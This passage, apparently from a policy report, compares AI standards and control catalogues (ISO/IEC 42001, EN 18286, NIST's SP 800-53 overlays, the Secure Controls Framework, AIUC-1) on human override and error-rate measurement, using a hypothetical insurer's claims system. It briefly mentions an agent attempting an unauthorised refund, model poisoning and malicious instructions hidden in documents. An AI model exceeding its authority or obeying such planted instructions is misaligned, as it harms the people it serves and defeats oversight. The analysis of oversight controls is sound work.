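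Surve and colleagues also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. Remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre finished.

The researchers could assess 51 of the 159 questions using the public record. They found nonconformities on 50 and conformity on one. The problems fell into four areas: governance, including what the company disclosed to the authorities; sensing, because the car lost track of the pedestrian's position; decision-making, because it moved when it should have stayed still; and human supervision, because remote staff may have lacked the time, authority or technical means to keep the car stopped.

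The diagnosis helps distinguish similar findings. Two of the major nonconformities concerned communication (clause 7.4) and the control of operations (clause 8.1). An ordinary audit report would give them the same severity, but with the diagnosis, a manager can see that the first calls for better disclosure and the second for changes to the car's control software.

The Cruise case cannot show that an audit would have prevented the accident. ISO and IEC published the standard two months after it happened, and the researchers knew what had gone wrong when they scored the evidence. Public accident reports also concentrate on failures, which explains why nearly every finding was negative. No one has shown that different assessors would agree. The software gives the same result for the same scores, but the scores are judgements, and a single analyst wrote the 159 questions.

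An insurer could adapt the idea by replacing the robot's layers with parts of its claims process, such as documents, policy wording, the model and the handlers. It would learn which practices were weak, but it would still have to measure the error rate itself. Surve and colleagues acknowledge that a practice can reach its target maturity without the system being safe or secure.

### Companion standards on impact and oversight

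Two companion documents from ISO and IEC give more detail, and both are guidance. ISO/IEC 42005, available since May 2025, covers AI system impact assessment. According to ISO (2025), organisations should assess a system from design through to its use after sale, and update the assessment as needed. The document's scope includes when to do assessments, how to document them, and how to integrate them into an AI management system (IEC, 2025). The insurer could use it to work out whom a wrong refusal harms and how badly, and then set a limit on that basis. An organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without using ISO/IEC 42005.

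ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, is more directly relevant. It became a draft international standard in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and the German enquiry on the draft closed on 16 February 2026. The draft covers how people control and monitor AI systems, and applies to all types of organisation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists it among the documents meant to guide tests of whether organisations comply with oversight rules. ISO/IEC 42105 could give auditors better questions to ask, but because it is guidance, it would not make oversight a requirement of ISO/IEC 42001.

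### Why Europe is writing its own standards

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing separate standards because the EU AI Act regulates AI systems themselves. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the Act uses the EU's product safety system, under which a high-risk AI system can be a product or part of one. The Act treats the provider of such a system similarly to a lift manufacturer, which has to show that each model is safe and for which a certificate of good management would not be enough.

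ISO/IEC 42001 does not fit this purpose well. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office found in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. It is therefore not a harmonised standard, which is one the European Commission requests to support a law. If the Commission finds that a harmonised standard reflects the law accurately, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this gives the standard a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

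CEN and CENELEC approved ISO/IEC (2023) as a European standard on 13 March 2026, without changes. Organisations can now buy it as EN ISO/IEC 42001. The name can cause confusion, because "EN" status does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

The harmonised standard on management is EN 18286, for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard published in support of the Act. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how an organisation works, because it specifies a quality management system. But in the draft, as Smith describes it, "quality" means compliance with the Act's obligations. A provider of a high-risk system cannot decide that human oversight is unnecessary, because Article 14 requires it. The draft also included tables that match its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company with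 an AI management system would not have to start again.

Human oversight and accuracy need standards of their own because they are properties of a system that its designers have to build and test. The draft on human oversight is part 3 of the AI trustworthiness framework series. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) describes the draft as containing terms, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The inclusion of requirements distinguishes it from ISO/IEC 42105. When the subject still belonged to part 1, the German engineering association VDE wrote an outline that listed topics such as how to build oversight into a system, what the deployer has to do, and what competence the instructions should require of overseers.

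Work on the series ran late. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* set out exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. As of late 2026, some of the main documents are further along than others.

| Document | Subject | State |
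|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted on 12 July 2026; reference in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, in enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; the German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| EN ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | European standard since March 2026, but not harmonised under the Act |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert, and those for the two drafts from CEN's *prEN 18229-1* and DIN (2026). The Commission also requested a standard on accuracy, which CEN and CENELEC planned to cover together with robustness in the same series. An accuracy standard would matter most to buyers if it specified how providers measure the figures that Article 15 requires them to declare.

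The EU has meanwhile postponed the duties that these standards support. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. If the standard on human oversight took as long, CEN and CENELEC could adopt it as late as the summer of 2027 and its reference would still appear there before the first deadline, but providers would have little time to redesign their systems.

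The insurer's claims system is probably not high-risk, but the insurer can still write the European oversight requirements into its purchase contract. If the vendor's instructions then state who must be able to override the system and when, control A.9.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 gives the insurer's auditors a reason to check that someone can override it.

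## How could the existing security catalogues be extended?

An organisation that already uses ISO/IEC 27001 or SP 800-53 could add controls on human override and error rates to that catalogue instead of also adopting ISO/IEC 42001. Both catalogues' formats allow this. However, most proposed extensions add protection against attacks on AI and leave the AI's wrong decisions to other standards. The main exception covers override and accuracy, but adds them to security controls that have other purposes.

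### Reading AI into the 93 ISO controls

*Adapting Existing Practices for ISMS-Certified Organizations in Support of Responsible AI* (Lau, Narayana Samy and colleagues, 2026) contains AI guidance for every control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. They propose it for Malaysian public offices, which are already required to have a certified ISMS. Most of these offices have barely begun to use AI, though a few have chatbots on their websites. Lau and colleagues argue that requiring certification to a new standard may be premature, because the offices would need new reporting lines and could not easily measure the return on the expense.

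The proposal keeps the existing risk process and adds to each stage. An office starts by describing its AI system in 12 fields, including the system's purpose, the people it affects, the limits of its knowledge and the metric for evaluating it. ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't specifically require any of this. But the worked example, a lender's system for scoring loan applicants, includes a metric without defining an acceptable result.

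The office then chooses from a list of 222 risks, which Lau and colleagues took from a study of government regulations and company policies. They matched each risk to one or more of Malaysia's seven principles for responsible AI. The list puts automated decisions about insurance eligibility under fairness and transparency, but not under "reliability, safety and control". An insurer that followed it would therefore check whether such decisions were fair and well explained, but not how often they were wrong. The list also includes "control override", but as a threat to security.

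The office ranks the risks of a system that mainly handles information by multiplying the system's level of automation by the confidentiality of its data, each rated from 1 to 5. The insurer's fully automated claims system, which uses confidential files, would score 5 × 3 = 15, or "high". It would score 15 whether it decided 4% or 40% of claims wrongly. If handlers began to review its decisions and the insurer lowered the automation level to 2, the score would fall to 6, or "low", even if the handlers caught no errors.

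For other uses, an organisation can replace confidentiality with safety or reputation. Lau and colleagues mention that loan scoring can affect an organisation's reputation. Reputation is closer to the quality of decisions, but it is a measure of harm to the organisation, and an insurer's reputation does not suffer when a customer quietly accepts a wrong refusal.

The guidance on individual controls is the most relevant part, because it includes several measures that the two security catalogues lack.

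| Measure | Control that Lau and colleagues attach it to | What that control normally requires |
|---|---|---|
| An appointed person can override the system's decisions | 8.18 Use of privileged utility programs | Restrict programs that can override system and application controls |
| Staff measure and record accuracy and similar metrics | 5.28 Collection of evidence | Collect and preserve evidence about security events |
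| Software must pass a performance threshold before use | 8.19 Installation of software on operational systems | Manage installation securely |
| Performance metrics help determine when to retrain the model | 8.32 Change management | Follow a change procedure |
| People can process cases by hand if the system fails | 5.22 Monitoring, review and change management of supplier services | Review suppliers' services and security practices |
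| A backup of the system makes it more reliable | 8.13 Information backup | Keep and test backup copies |

No other proposal to extend a security catalogue covers override and error rates as fully. But the measures are weak because they are attached to these controls. Under control 8.18, an auditor could object if too many staff had the tools to override the system, but not if nobody could reverse a refusal. An insurer with no privileged utility programs could leave 8.18, and the override measure with it, out of its Statement of Applicability.

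The other matches have similar problems. Organisations usually collect evidence after an incident, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge, whereas the insurer needs to measure accuracy every month. A backup copy of the claims model will wrongly refuse the same claims as the original. The guidance under control 8.16 (Monitoring activities), a natural place for error-rate monitoring, is about side-channel attacks, in which an attacker deduces secrets from clues such as how long a program takes to run.

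Lau and colleagues don't specify how many decisions to check, who determines the right answer, or how quickly someone must be able to reverse a wrong one. They also haven't tried the proposal in a certified organisation.

An insurer could get the same savings without changing what the 93 controls mean. ISO/IEC 27001 allows it to write its own override and error-rate controls, which the same auditors would check. The longer list of risks would help with this if the insurer added "wrong decisions" to it.

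### A division of labour in Germany

Pötsch would instead put security and the quality of decisions into separate standards. The proposal's four AI modules would extend IT-Grundschutz, the catalogue of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). A new standard, BSI 200-5, would specify an AI management system.

Pötsch derived the modules in four steps:

1. Identify common uses of AI, both generative and older kinds.
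2. Describe the hardware, models, processes and data behind each use.
3. Match these to the modules that IT-Grundschutz already has.
4. Write new modules for whatever is left over, based on an analysis of its risks.

If the insurer ran its claims model on a cloud service, for example, existing modules would cover cloud use, outsourcing, backup and data protection. They would not fully cover the model or its training data, so Pötsch proposes modules for these, along with one on AI governance and one on the platform that runs the model.

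This comparison was against ENISA's *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, whose three layers cover general cybersecurity, measures specific to AI, and measures for particular industries. Since every layer concerns security, the comparison can only reveal gaps in security.

Pötsch deals with this partly by deciding what belongs in each management system. In the data module, the ISMS protects data against unauthorised access, loss and manipulation, while the AIMS covers their quality, timeliness and relevance. In the model module, the ISMS covers manipulation and other security risks, and the AIMS adds transparency and traceability. Pötsch also notes that some questions of transparency are outside the chief information security officer's remit.

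This division is clearer than the one in the ISO standards, which do not define exactly where an ISMS ends and an AIMS begins. But Pötsch assigns data quality to the AIMS and does not mention whether decisions are correct. An insurer could have accurate data and still misapply its flood exclusion. The proposal's stated aim is compliance with Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires accuracy as well as cybersecurity, but the four modules address only cybersecurity.

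Human override and accuracy could therefore be added only through BSI 200-5. Pötsch wants it to adopt the structure of ISO/IEC 42001, add the requirements of the AI Act and make the technical controls more concrete. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so adding its requirements to BSI 200-5 could make oversight compulsory, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it optional. The insurer's claims system is probably not high-risk, so the insurer's customers would benefit only if BSI 200-5 applied the same rules to systems that are not high-risk.

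The modules and the standard therefore depend on each other. If the Federal Office adopted only the modules, German organisations could protect their AI systems better but would have no new rule about wrong decisions. Pötsch suggested including both in Grundschutz++, the new version of the catalogue that the office was developing in 2024.

ISO and IEC also have separate projects for AI, including ISO/IEC 27090 on security and ISO/IEC 27091 on privacy, according to *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (van der Veer, 2024). Pötsch describes ISO/IEC 27090 as guidance on AI cybersecurity. The insurer could use it to protect its model from tampering, but would need another document on how to count wrong refusals. ETSI, a European standards body, has a security baseline for AI with a principle on human responsibility, which is closer to override. To turn such a principle into a control, an organisation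 still has to decide who can change a decision, by what means and how fast.

### NIST's overlays for AI

The largest project to extend a security catalogue is NIST's series of overlays for AI, which the agency announced with a concept paper in August (NIST, 2025). Kat Megas of NIST told MeriTalk that workshop participants valued the agency's Cybersecurity Framework but also wanted guidance on specific security controls.

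Besides changing the selection of controls, an overlay can fill in values that SP 800-53 leaves open, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* page describes five planned overlays:

- generative AI, such as an assistant that writes summaries
- predictive AI, including automated decisions such as reviewing job applications and approving credit
- single AI agents, which work with "limited human supervision"
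- groups of agents that work together, also with limited supervision
- security controls for AI developers.

The insurer's claims system fits best under predictive AI. In October 2026, NIST renamed the series, which it had usually called COSAiS, to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The change followed an executive order that required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page still limits the overlays to protecting "the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of information and users".

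*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) explains how NIST chooses controls. NIST describes a use of AI, assesses its cybersecurity risks, selects and adapts controls for each risk, and then looks for gaps between those controls and the ones an organisation already has. One example is model poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts a model to make it behave wrongly. Pillitteri and Vassilev match this risk to 11 controls, including least privilege, system monitoring and software integrity checks.

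The result depends on which risks are listed at the start. Nearly all the risks that Pillitteri and Vassilev list for generative AI are attacks or leaks, such as poisoned training data, malicious instructions hidden in a document, and attempts to extract private information. The process will therefore lead to controls for a claims model that refuses valid claims because it was poisoned, but not for one that refuses them because its developers trained it badly, since that risk is not on the list.

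### The controls selected for predictive AI

In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. Its 11 worked examples are all existing SP 800-53 controls.

| Control | What the outline adds |
|---|---|
| AC-6 Least privilege | Give people, services and AI agents only the access they need |
| CM-2 Baseline configuration | Include models, data pipelines and machine learning software in the recorded setup |
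| CM-4 Impact analyses | Consider how a change could affect the model's behaviour |
| RA-5 Vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals based on risk |
| SA-11(2) Threat modeling and vulnerability analyses | Keep track of threats to the model, its data and its tools |
| SA-15(1) Quality metrics | Set levels that a model should meet before deployment |
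| SA-15(8) Reuse of threat and vulnerability information | Apply lessons from earlier AI deployments |
| SC-5(3) Detection and monitoring | Treat activity outside performance thresholds as a possible sign of attack |
| SC-7(10) Prevent exfiltration | Stop attackers from extracting the model or its training data |
| SI-3(8) Detect unauthorized commands | Check inputs for system commands |
| SI-4(2) Automated tools and mechanisms for real-time analysis | Detect attempts to poison, deceive or extract information from the model |

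The outline names 48 more controls that NIST might include, such as continuous monitoring (CA-7), output filtering (SI-15), fail-safe procedures (SI-17) and checks on personal information (SI-18). None of these four requires anyone to count or reverse wrong decisions. The outline does not yet explain how NIST would adapt the 48 controls to AI.

Two of the worked examples come close to covering errors. Under CM-4, NIST warns that even a minor change of configuration could introduce bias or drift, or make outputs less accurate, and it extends the analysis of changes to cover the model's behaviour. The insurer would have to consider accuracy before installing a new version, but it could do so in a written assessment without testing the system on any claims. CM-4 would also give it no reason to repeat the assessment if a new kind of storm damage raised the error rate while the configuration stayed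 the same.

SA-15(1) is more promising. According to the outline, organisations are not expected to deploy a model unless it meets their own quality metrics. If an insurer chose an error rate below 5% as one of these metrics, it would have a rule on validation before use. However, NIST describes the metrics as benchmarks for "resilience against known attack types", so the insurer could instead choose the share of planted malicious inputs that its model resists, and a model that scored well on that could still perform badly on ordinary claims.

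SC-5(3) is based on a similar assumption. The insurer would monitor performance thresholds to detect an attacker flooding or corrupting the system. If performance fell for another reason, the security team might investigate, find no attacker and close the alert, even though customers were still receiving wrong refusals.

Even these additions would bind organisations only loosely. NIST leaves the requirement itself unchanged in all 11 examples. In 10 of them it changes only the discussion that accompanies the control, and in the other, RA-5, it also sets a value for how often to scan. The discussion explains a control without adding to what an organisation must do, so an assessor would have trouble failing an insurer for ignoring it. NIST also says the overlays are voluntary.

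The layout of the overlay makes it harder to add a human override. Each worked control has a line for the relevant attacks, which NIST takes from its own classification of attacks on AI. A claims handler who reverses a bad refusal is not stopping an attack, so that line would be blank in a control that gave her this power.

NIST planned to release a full draft for public comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. In late October 2026, its project page still listed the January outline as the latest draft.

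### A job applicant whom the overlay would miss

One of the outline's examples shows what a focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability leaves out. A company uses predictive AI to read applicants' CVs, predict who will succeed and screen out the rest. It then updates the model based on how interviews and hires turn out.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and 100 of them would be good at it. The system selects 150 for interview, including 70 of the good candidates, and rejects the other 30 along with 820 unsuitable ones. The overlay's controls could all work perfectly, so that nobody steals a CV, alters a record or interrupts the service, and those 30 people would still lose the chance of a job they could do well.

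Updating the model would not reveal the 30 good candidates it rejected either. Interviews would show that 80 of the 150 selected candidates were unsuitable, so the model could learn to avoid people like them. But the company never meets the 30 good candidates, so the model may go on rejecting similar people. To find this kind of error, the company would have to interview some rejected applicants at random. If it interviewed 100 of the 850, it could expect to find three or four good candidates.

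The company will miss errors unless it looks for them, just as an insurer that counts only successful appeals will miss wrongful denials that nobody appealed. A control written to detect attackers doesn't require the company to look for these errors.

The EU AI Act classes systems that filter job applications as high-risk, so Article 14 will require that a person be able to override them. An American employer that relied on the overlay alone would have no equivalent rule. The concept paper, as quoted in CDO Magazine, includes plans to address "the security of the output" where appropriate, but a secure system can still reject an applicant by mistake.

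NIST recognises the problem elsewhere. Pillitteri and Vassilev list "Model Drift & Unexpected or Inaccurate Results" among the challenges for the Cyber AI Profile, a separate project that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST also recommends its AI Risk Management Framework for trustworthiness, and organisations can use it with the overlays. But neither framework is a catalogue of controls. Organisations that want specific security controls, as the participants in Megas's workshop did, might also want controls for wrong decisions.

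Incident response may offer another way to extend the catalogues. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers harm from malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks, and lists an update of SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, as future work. If the update treated a run of wrong refusals as an incident, security teams would have a reason to respond. They would still depend on someone else to notice the errors, because an incident process starts only after somebody reports a problem.

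### What an overlay for wrong decisions could contain

NIST asked reviewers of the outline to identify gaps, including any that would need controls not yet in SP 800-53. Adapting existing controls could meet most of the insurer's needs, as in the illustrative overlay below.

| Control | Change | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| SA-15(1) Quality metrics | Require metrics for errors and consistency | A new version goes live only if tests show that fewer than 5% of its decisions are wrong and that at least 98% of claims get the same decision in five runs |
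| CM-4 Impact analyses | Require a test of decisions after each change | Software runs 3,000 past claims through the old and new versions, and handlers judge those on which they disagree |
| CA-7 Continuous monitoring | Make the error rate a required metric, with a sample size and an alarm | Handlers judge 300 random claims every month |
| IR-4 Incident handling | Count a confirmed rise in errors as an incident | Handlers approve every decision until the insurer has fixed the fault |
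| New control on human override | Give named people the power to reject, replace or reverse decisions and to stop the system | A handler can reverse any refusal without a manager's permission |

The first four rows fill in values or add a sentence to controls that many organisations already operate, and only the override needs a control of its own.

The insurance industry could write this itself rather than wait for NIST. According to Pillitteri and Vassilev, "any stakeholder or community of interest" can create an overlay. A trade association could publish one for claims systems, and a corporate client could require it in a contract. Unless a contract or regulator required it, though, the insurers with the highest error rates would have the least reason to adopt it.

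### The case for one catalogue

The practical argument for extending a security catalogue is that organisations already have the people and procedures to apply it. Lau and colleagues point out that Malaysia's public offices have assigned roles for running an information security management system, which regulations require them to keep. In the United States, NIST (2025) told prospective participants in its webinar that organisations "don't have to start from scratch" to secure AI systems. Assessors can also use SP 800-53A, the existing guide to checking SP 800-53 controls.

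This argument is strongest for small organisations. An insurer with three compliance staff could add two controls to its annual audit fairly easily, but might never build a second management system. Applying even modest controls would help its customers more than a thorough standard it puts off for years.

A control on error rates would also be harder to avoid in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 than in ISO/IEC 42001. Every organisation with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would have to adopt the control or explain its absence, even if it had never adopted ISO/IEC 42001.

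Attacks and ordinary errors can also look the same at first. If the insurer's error rate jumps from 4% to 9% in a week, an intruder may have tampered with the model, or a storm may have brought in thousands of unusual claims. A security team investigating alone may miss the storm, and a claims department may retrain the model without noticing the intruder. With one set of controls, both would receive the alarm. Security staff would also benefit, because they can use a drop in performance as a sign of attack only if somebody measures performance.

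### The case against

Critics of a single catalogue can object that security teams lack the authority to deal with wrong decisions. An insurer's chief information security officer can block an account or disconnect a server, but usually cannot order the claims department to pay a wrongly denied claim for a flooded kitchen. The officer could not change the error rate even if the insurer made her responsible for it.

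This is a good reason to choose the control's owner carefully, but not to leave the control out of the catalogue. The catalogues already contain controls that other departments carry out. Personnel staff usually do the background checks in Annex A, and building managers look after the locks. Under ISO/IEC 27001, each risk has an owner, and Lau and colleagues stress that owners must be able to monitor their risks and implement the controls. The head of claims could own the risk of wrong refusals within the same ISMS.

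The objection about skill is harder to answer. A security analyst can spot a suspicious login in a log, but she would need to know the policy wording, and often the case law, to spot a wrong refusal. Auditors would face the same difficulty. Pötsch expects that consultants and penetration testers (who look for weaknesses by attacking a system) would need only additional training, but that Germany would need separately qualified auditors for AI management systems. Much of the saving would disappear if the insurer had to bring a second specialist to every security audit.

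A catalogue can also lose its focus. Once it covers wrong decisions, people will ask for it to include bias, explanations and the effects of AI on jobs. Security staff, who now have 93 controls to consider, might then give less attention to the ones that stop intruders. The committee would also have more to keep up to date, and some of its members already doubt that it can keep pace with changes in technology, according to ISO27001security. The proposal to revise ISO/IEC 27002 dates only from 11 June 2026, according to *ISO/IEC PWI 27002* (2026), a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS).

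The committee member who wrote the ISO27001security account has suggested making ISO/IEC 27002 much shorter, with a summary of each area of security and references to specialist standards for the details, including one on AI security. Separate teams could then revise their own parts without holding up the rest. The same member and another expert pointed out that a new control needs a new risk to justify it, and that ISO/IEC 27002 doesn't describe risks explicitly. A control on error rates would face this problem, because the committee would first have to agree that a wrong decision is an information risk.

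OCC (2026), a framework from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for examining banks' use of AI, covers these subjects together without treating them all as security. Its 16 components include separate ones for cybersecurity, human-in-the-loop controls, performance monitoring and testing. A bank can therefore assign each component to the staff who understand it, and examiners can still cover them all in one review.

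The security catalogues could adopt this arrangement by adding one short control. It might require an organisation to name an owner outside the security team for each AI system that makes decisions, set an acceptable error rate and measure the system against it, and give named people the power to override the system. The details of sampling and drills could stay in a specialist standard. The catalogues would then keep most of their focus on security, and people with the right skills would judge whether the system's decisions are correct.

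An insurer could still exclude such a control by arguing that a wrong refusal is not a security failure, but a client could ask to see that reason in the insurer's Statement of Applicability.

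## What do the newer AI control catalogues require?

Several newer catalogues have controls on wrong AI outputs and on people's ability to intervene. The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) requires two people to confirm AI-generated evidence before an organisation acts on that evidence alone. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires outside experts to test for false outputs every three months. Neither control sets a maximum error rate, and AIUC-1 makes human override optional. The insurer could take much of its testing from these catalogues but would have to set its own error limits.

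### The Secure Controls Framework

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a free catalogue of security and data protection controls. Release 2026.2 contains 1,534 controls in 34 domains, one of which covers AI and autonomous technologies (AAT). According to the SCF's *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomous Technologies (AAT)*, this domain addresses unintended outcomes as well as security failures. Its examples include biased decisions and autonomous decisions without adequate human oversight. The insurer's 400 wrong decisions a month would therefore fall within the domain's purpose, whereas NIST's overlays address confidentiality, integrity and availability.

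Three of the domain's controls are especially relevant to the insurer.

| Control | Requirement in brief | Number, test or process? |
|---|---|---|
| AAT-10.4 Safety demonstration | Show that the system is safe, that its remaining risk is tolerable and that it can fail safely | A test, with a limit that the organisation sets |
| AAT-22.2 Oversight measures | Match oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use | A process |
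| AAT-22.3 Separate verification | Do not act solely on AI-generated evidence until two competent people have confirmed it | A number, but of reviewers and not of errors |

AAT-10 covers the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI systems. The Secure Controls Framework's *AI TEVV Safety Demonstration* requires a system to fail safely "particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". This goes further than the fail-safe procedures in SP 800-53, which apply when a system malfunctions. The insurer's system could be working normally when it receives a claim unlike any its developers planned for, such as storm damage to a houseboat. Staff could test this by giving it 200 such claims and counting how many it passes to a handler instead of deciding itself.

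The insurer would choose the pass mark. If the system passed on 170 of the 200 claims and decided the other 30, one insurer could accept that result and another with a lower risk tolerance could reject it. The test would also miss many everyday errors. For example, a system that misreads the flood exclusion makes mistakes on ordinary flood claims, which its developers did intend it to decide.

Under the Secure Controls Framework's *AI & Autonomous Technologies Oversight Measures*, the insurer could have handlers approve every refusal but check only a sample of small payments. An auditor could object if the insurer watched its claims system no more closely than it watched a tool that sorts the post. The control gives the auditor little guidance on whether handlers should review 5% of refusals or 50%.

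The Secure Controls Framework's *AI & Autonomous Technologies Separate Verification* is much stricter. It requires "at least two (2) individuals with the necessary competence, training and authority" to verify the evidence separately. The wording resembles the rule on biometric matches in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but the control is not limited to biometrics.

The insurer can estimate the effect of adding a second reviewer. Suppose it refuses a claim only if two handlers confirm the refusal, and otherwise pays. As before, each handler catches 60% of the wrong refusals and wrongly overturns 3% of the correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer changes the results as follows.

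| | No review | One handler | Two handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 300 | 120 | 48 |
| Wrong payments | 100 | 151 | about 200 |
| Total errors | 400 | 271 | about 250 |
| Hours of review a month | 0 | 200 | 400 |

The second handler removes 72 wrong refusals but adds about 49 wrong payments. The insurer might accept that exchange, because a wrong refusal usually harms a family more than a wrong payment harms an insurer. But real handlers often make the same mistakes. If both misunderstand the flood exclusion, the second review takes 200 hours and catches few more errors.

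The word "solely" could also let the insurer avoid the rule. Its system decides claims from forms, photographs and surveyors' reports, all of which come from people. The insurer could argue that it never acts solely on AI-generated evidence, even if no employee reads those documents. This argument would be weaker for a face recognition match because the match itself is the evidence.

The SCF expanded its AI domain in the release described in Secure Controls Framework's *SCF 2025.3*. Of the 78 new controls, 42 were in this domain. Many came from volunteer experts, who wrote controls for risks that no law or recognised standard yet addressed. Their subjects include:

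- anomaly detection and human oversight (AAT-16.11)
- keeping a person involved, and escalation (AAT-16.12)
- a kill switch for agents (AAT-29.13)
- drift in an agent's behaviour (AAT-29.18)
- the workload and manipulation of human reviewers (AAT-31).

AAT-31 lists a handler's workload as a risk in its own right, while most oversight rules concentrate on her powers. A handler with full authority to override the system may still miss its errors if she has three minutes for a six-minute review. An insurer that adopts the control should turn it into a limit, such as 40 refusals per handler in a four-hour shift.

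### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC-1 is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private US firm. In July 2026, AIUC sent the standard's requirements to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the 15 July release, which has 51 requirements in force across six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

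AIUC-1 applies to a single agent deployment, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system. Companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, an auditing firm accredited for the standard. AIUC defines an agent as a system that chooses and carries out actions with some autonomy. The insurer's claims system would probably qualify if it sends letters and payments itself, but a model that only labels claims for a handler might not.

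The standard lists core measures ("shoulds") and supplemental measures ("mays") under each requirement. Six requirements relate most directly to errors and reliability.

| Requirement | What it covers | Number, test or process? |
|---|---|---|
| D001 Prevent hallucinated outputs | Fact-checking, citations and flags on uncertain answers | A process |
| D002 Third-party testing for hallucinations | Outside tests at least every three months | A test without a pass mark |
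| D003 Restrict unsafe tool calls | Approved functions, rate limits, transaction caps and logs | Technical limits, with values that the organisation sets |
| D004 Third-party testing of tool calls | Outside tests at least every three months | A test without a pass mark |
| E003 AI failure plan for hallucinations | A plan for false outputs that cause customers substantial financial loss | A process |
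| E004 Assign accountability | A named person to approve each type of significant change | A process, with one figure as an example |

D002 improves on the security catalogues and ISO/IEC 42001 because it requires output testing at a fixed interval. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, which reproduces an earlier release, lists the test as mandatory and requires a report showing which risks the testers covered, how they tested them, what they found, and when the company will fix the problems.

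But D002 sets neither a sample size nor a maximum share of false outputs. A report showing false statements in 30% of answers could satisfy the wording if the company recorded a plan for reducing them. AIUC reviews the results before it issues a certificate and might refuse one in that case. A buyer still cannot learn a certified agent's rate of false outputs from D002, so the buyer should ask for the test report.

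AIUC-1 covers an agent's actions better than its statements. Under D003, the insurer would limit its agent to approved functions and cap its transactions. AIUC's response to the FSB gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company using the agent shows which payment tools it can use, what its limits are and what the logs recorded. Testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority, as D004 requires.

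These tests would not detect a bad decision within the agent's authority. If the insurer has authorised its agent to refuse claims, refusing a valid one involves no unauthorised action, restricted information or decision outside the agent's intended scope.

### A hallucination test does not give an error rate

A hallucination test could also miss most of the insurer's wrong refusals. Suppose that 30 of the 300 wrong refusals cite a hallucinated exclusion, while the other 270 misapply a real one. Testers who check only whether the cited exclusion exists would pass all 270 of these errors of judgement.

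Schellman describes technical tests based on adversarial scenarios, in which testers try to provoke failures such as hallucinations, data leaks and harmful outputs. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but a false answer in 20 of 100 attempts doesn't mean that the system decides 20% of ordinary claims wrongly. To estimate the actual error rate, the insurer needs to test the system on a random sample of its real claims.

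The insurer can use other parts of AIUC-1 to fill this gap. C001 requires a company to define the risks of its system and grade their severity, and the insurer could list "refuses a valid claim" as a high-severity risk. Under C005, it would then need safeguards against that output. C012 would require outside experts with skills relevant to the risk to test for it at least every three months. The insurer could appoint experienced claims handlers from another firm, who would know how to apply the policy wording.

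This is probably the best use of AIUC-1 for a system that makes decisions, but it depends on the insurer choosing the right risk. An insurer that lists only offensive language and leaked data will never have its refusals tested. A corporate client could prevent that by writing the risk, the sample size and a maximum error rate into its contract.

Three months is also a long time between tests for a system that decides 10,000 claims a month. If the error rate rose from 4% to 9% the day after a test, the system could make 1,500 extra wrong decisions before the next one. Outside tests are more independent than the insurer's own monthly samples but cannot replace them.

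E004 contains the standard's only figure for a change in performance. AIUC suggests that a company require approval for changes that move performance on evaluations by 10% in either direction. The effect of this threshold depends on what the evaluation measures:

- If it measures accuracy, the insurer's system could fall from 96% to 88% without reaching the threshold, although its errors would triple from 400 to 1,200 a month.
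- If it measures the error rate, a rise from 4% to 4.4% would reach the threshold, although a sample of 300 claims could not reliably detect so small a change.

The figure is only an example, and the insurer should replace it with a limit on the number of additional wrong decisions it will accept. Other changes, such as choosing a different model, require approval whatever their effect.

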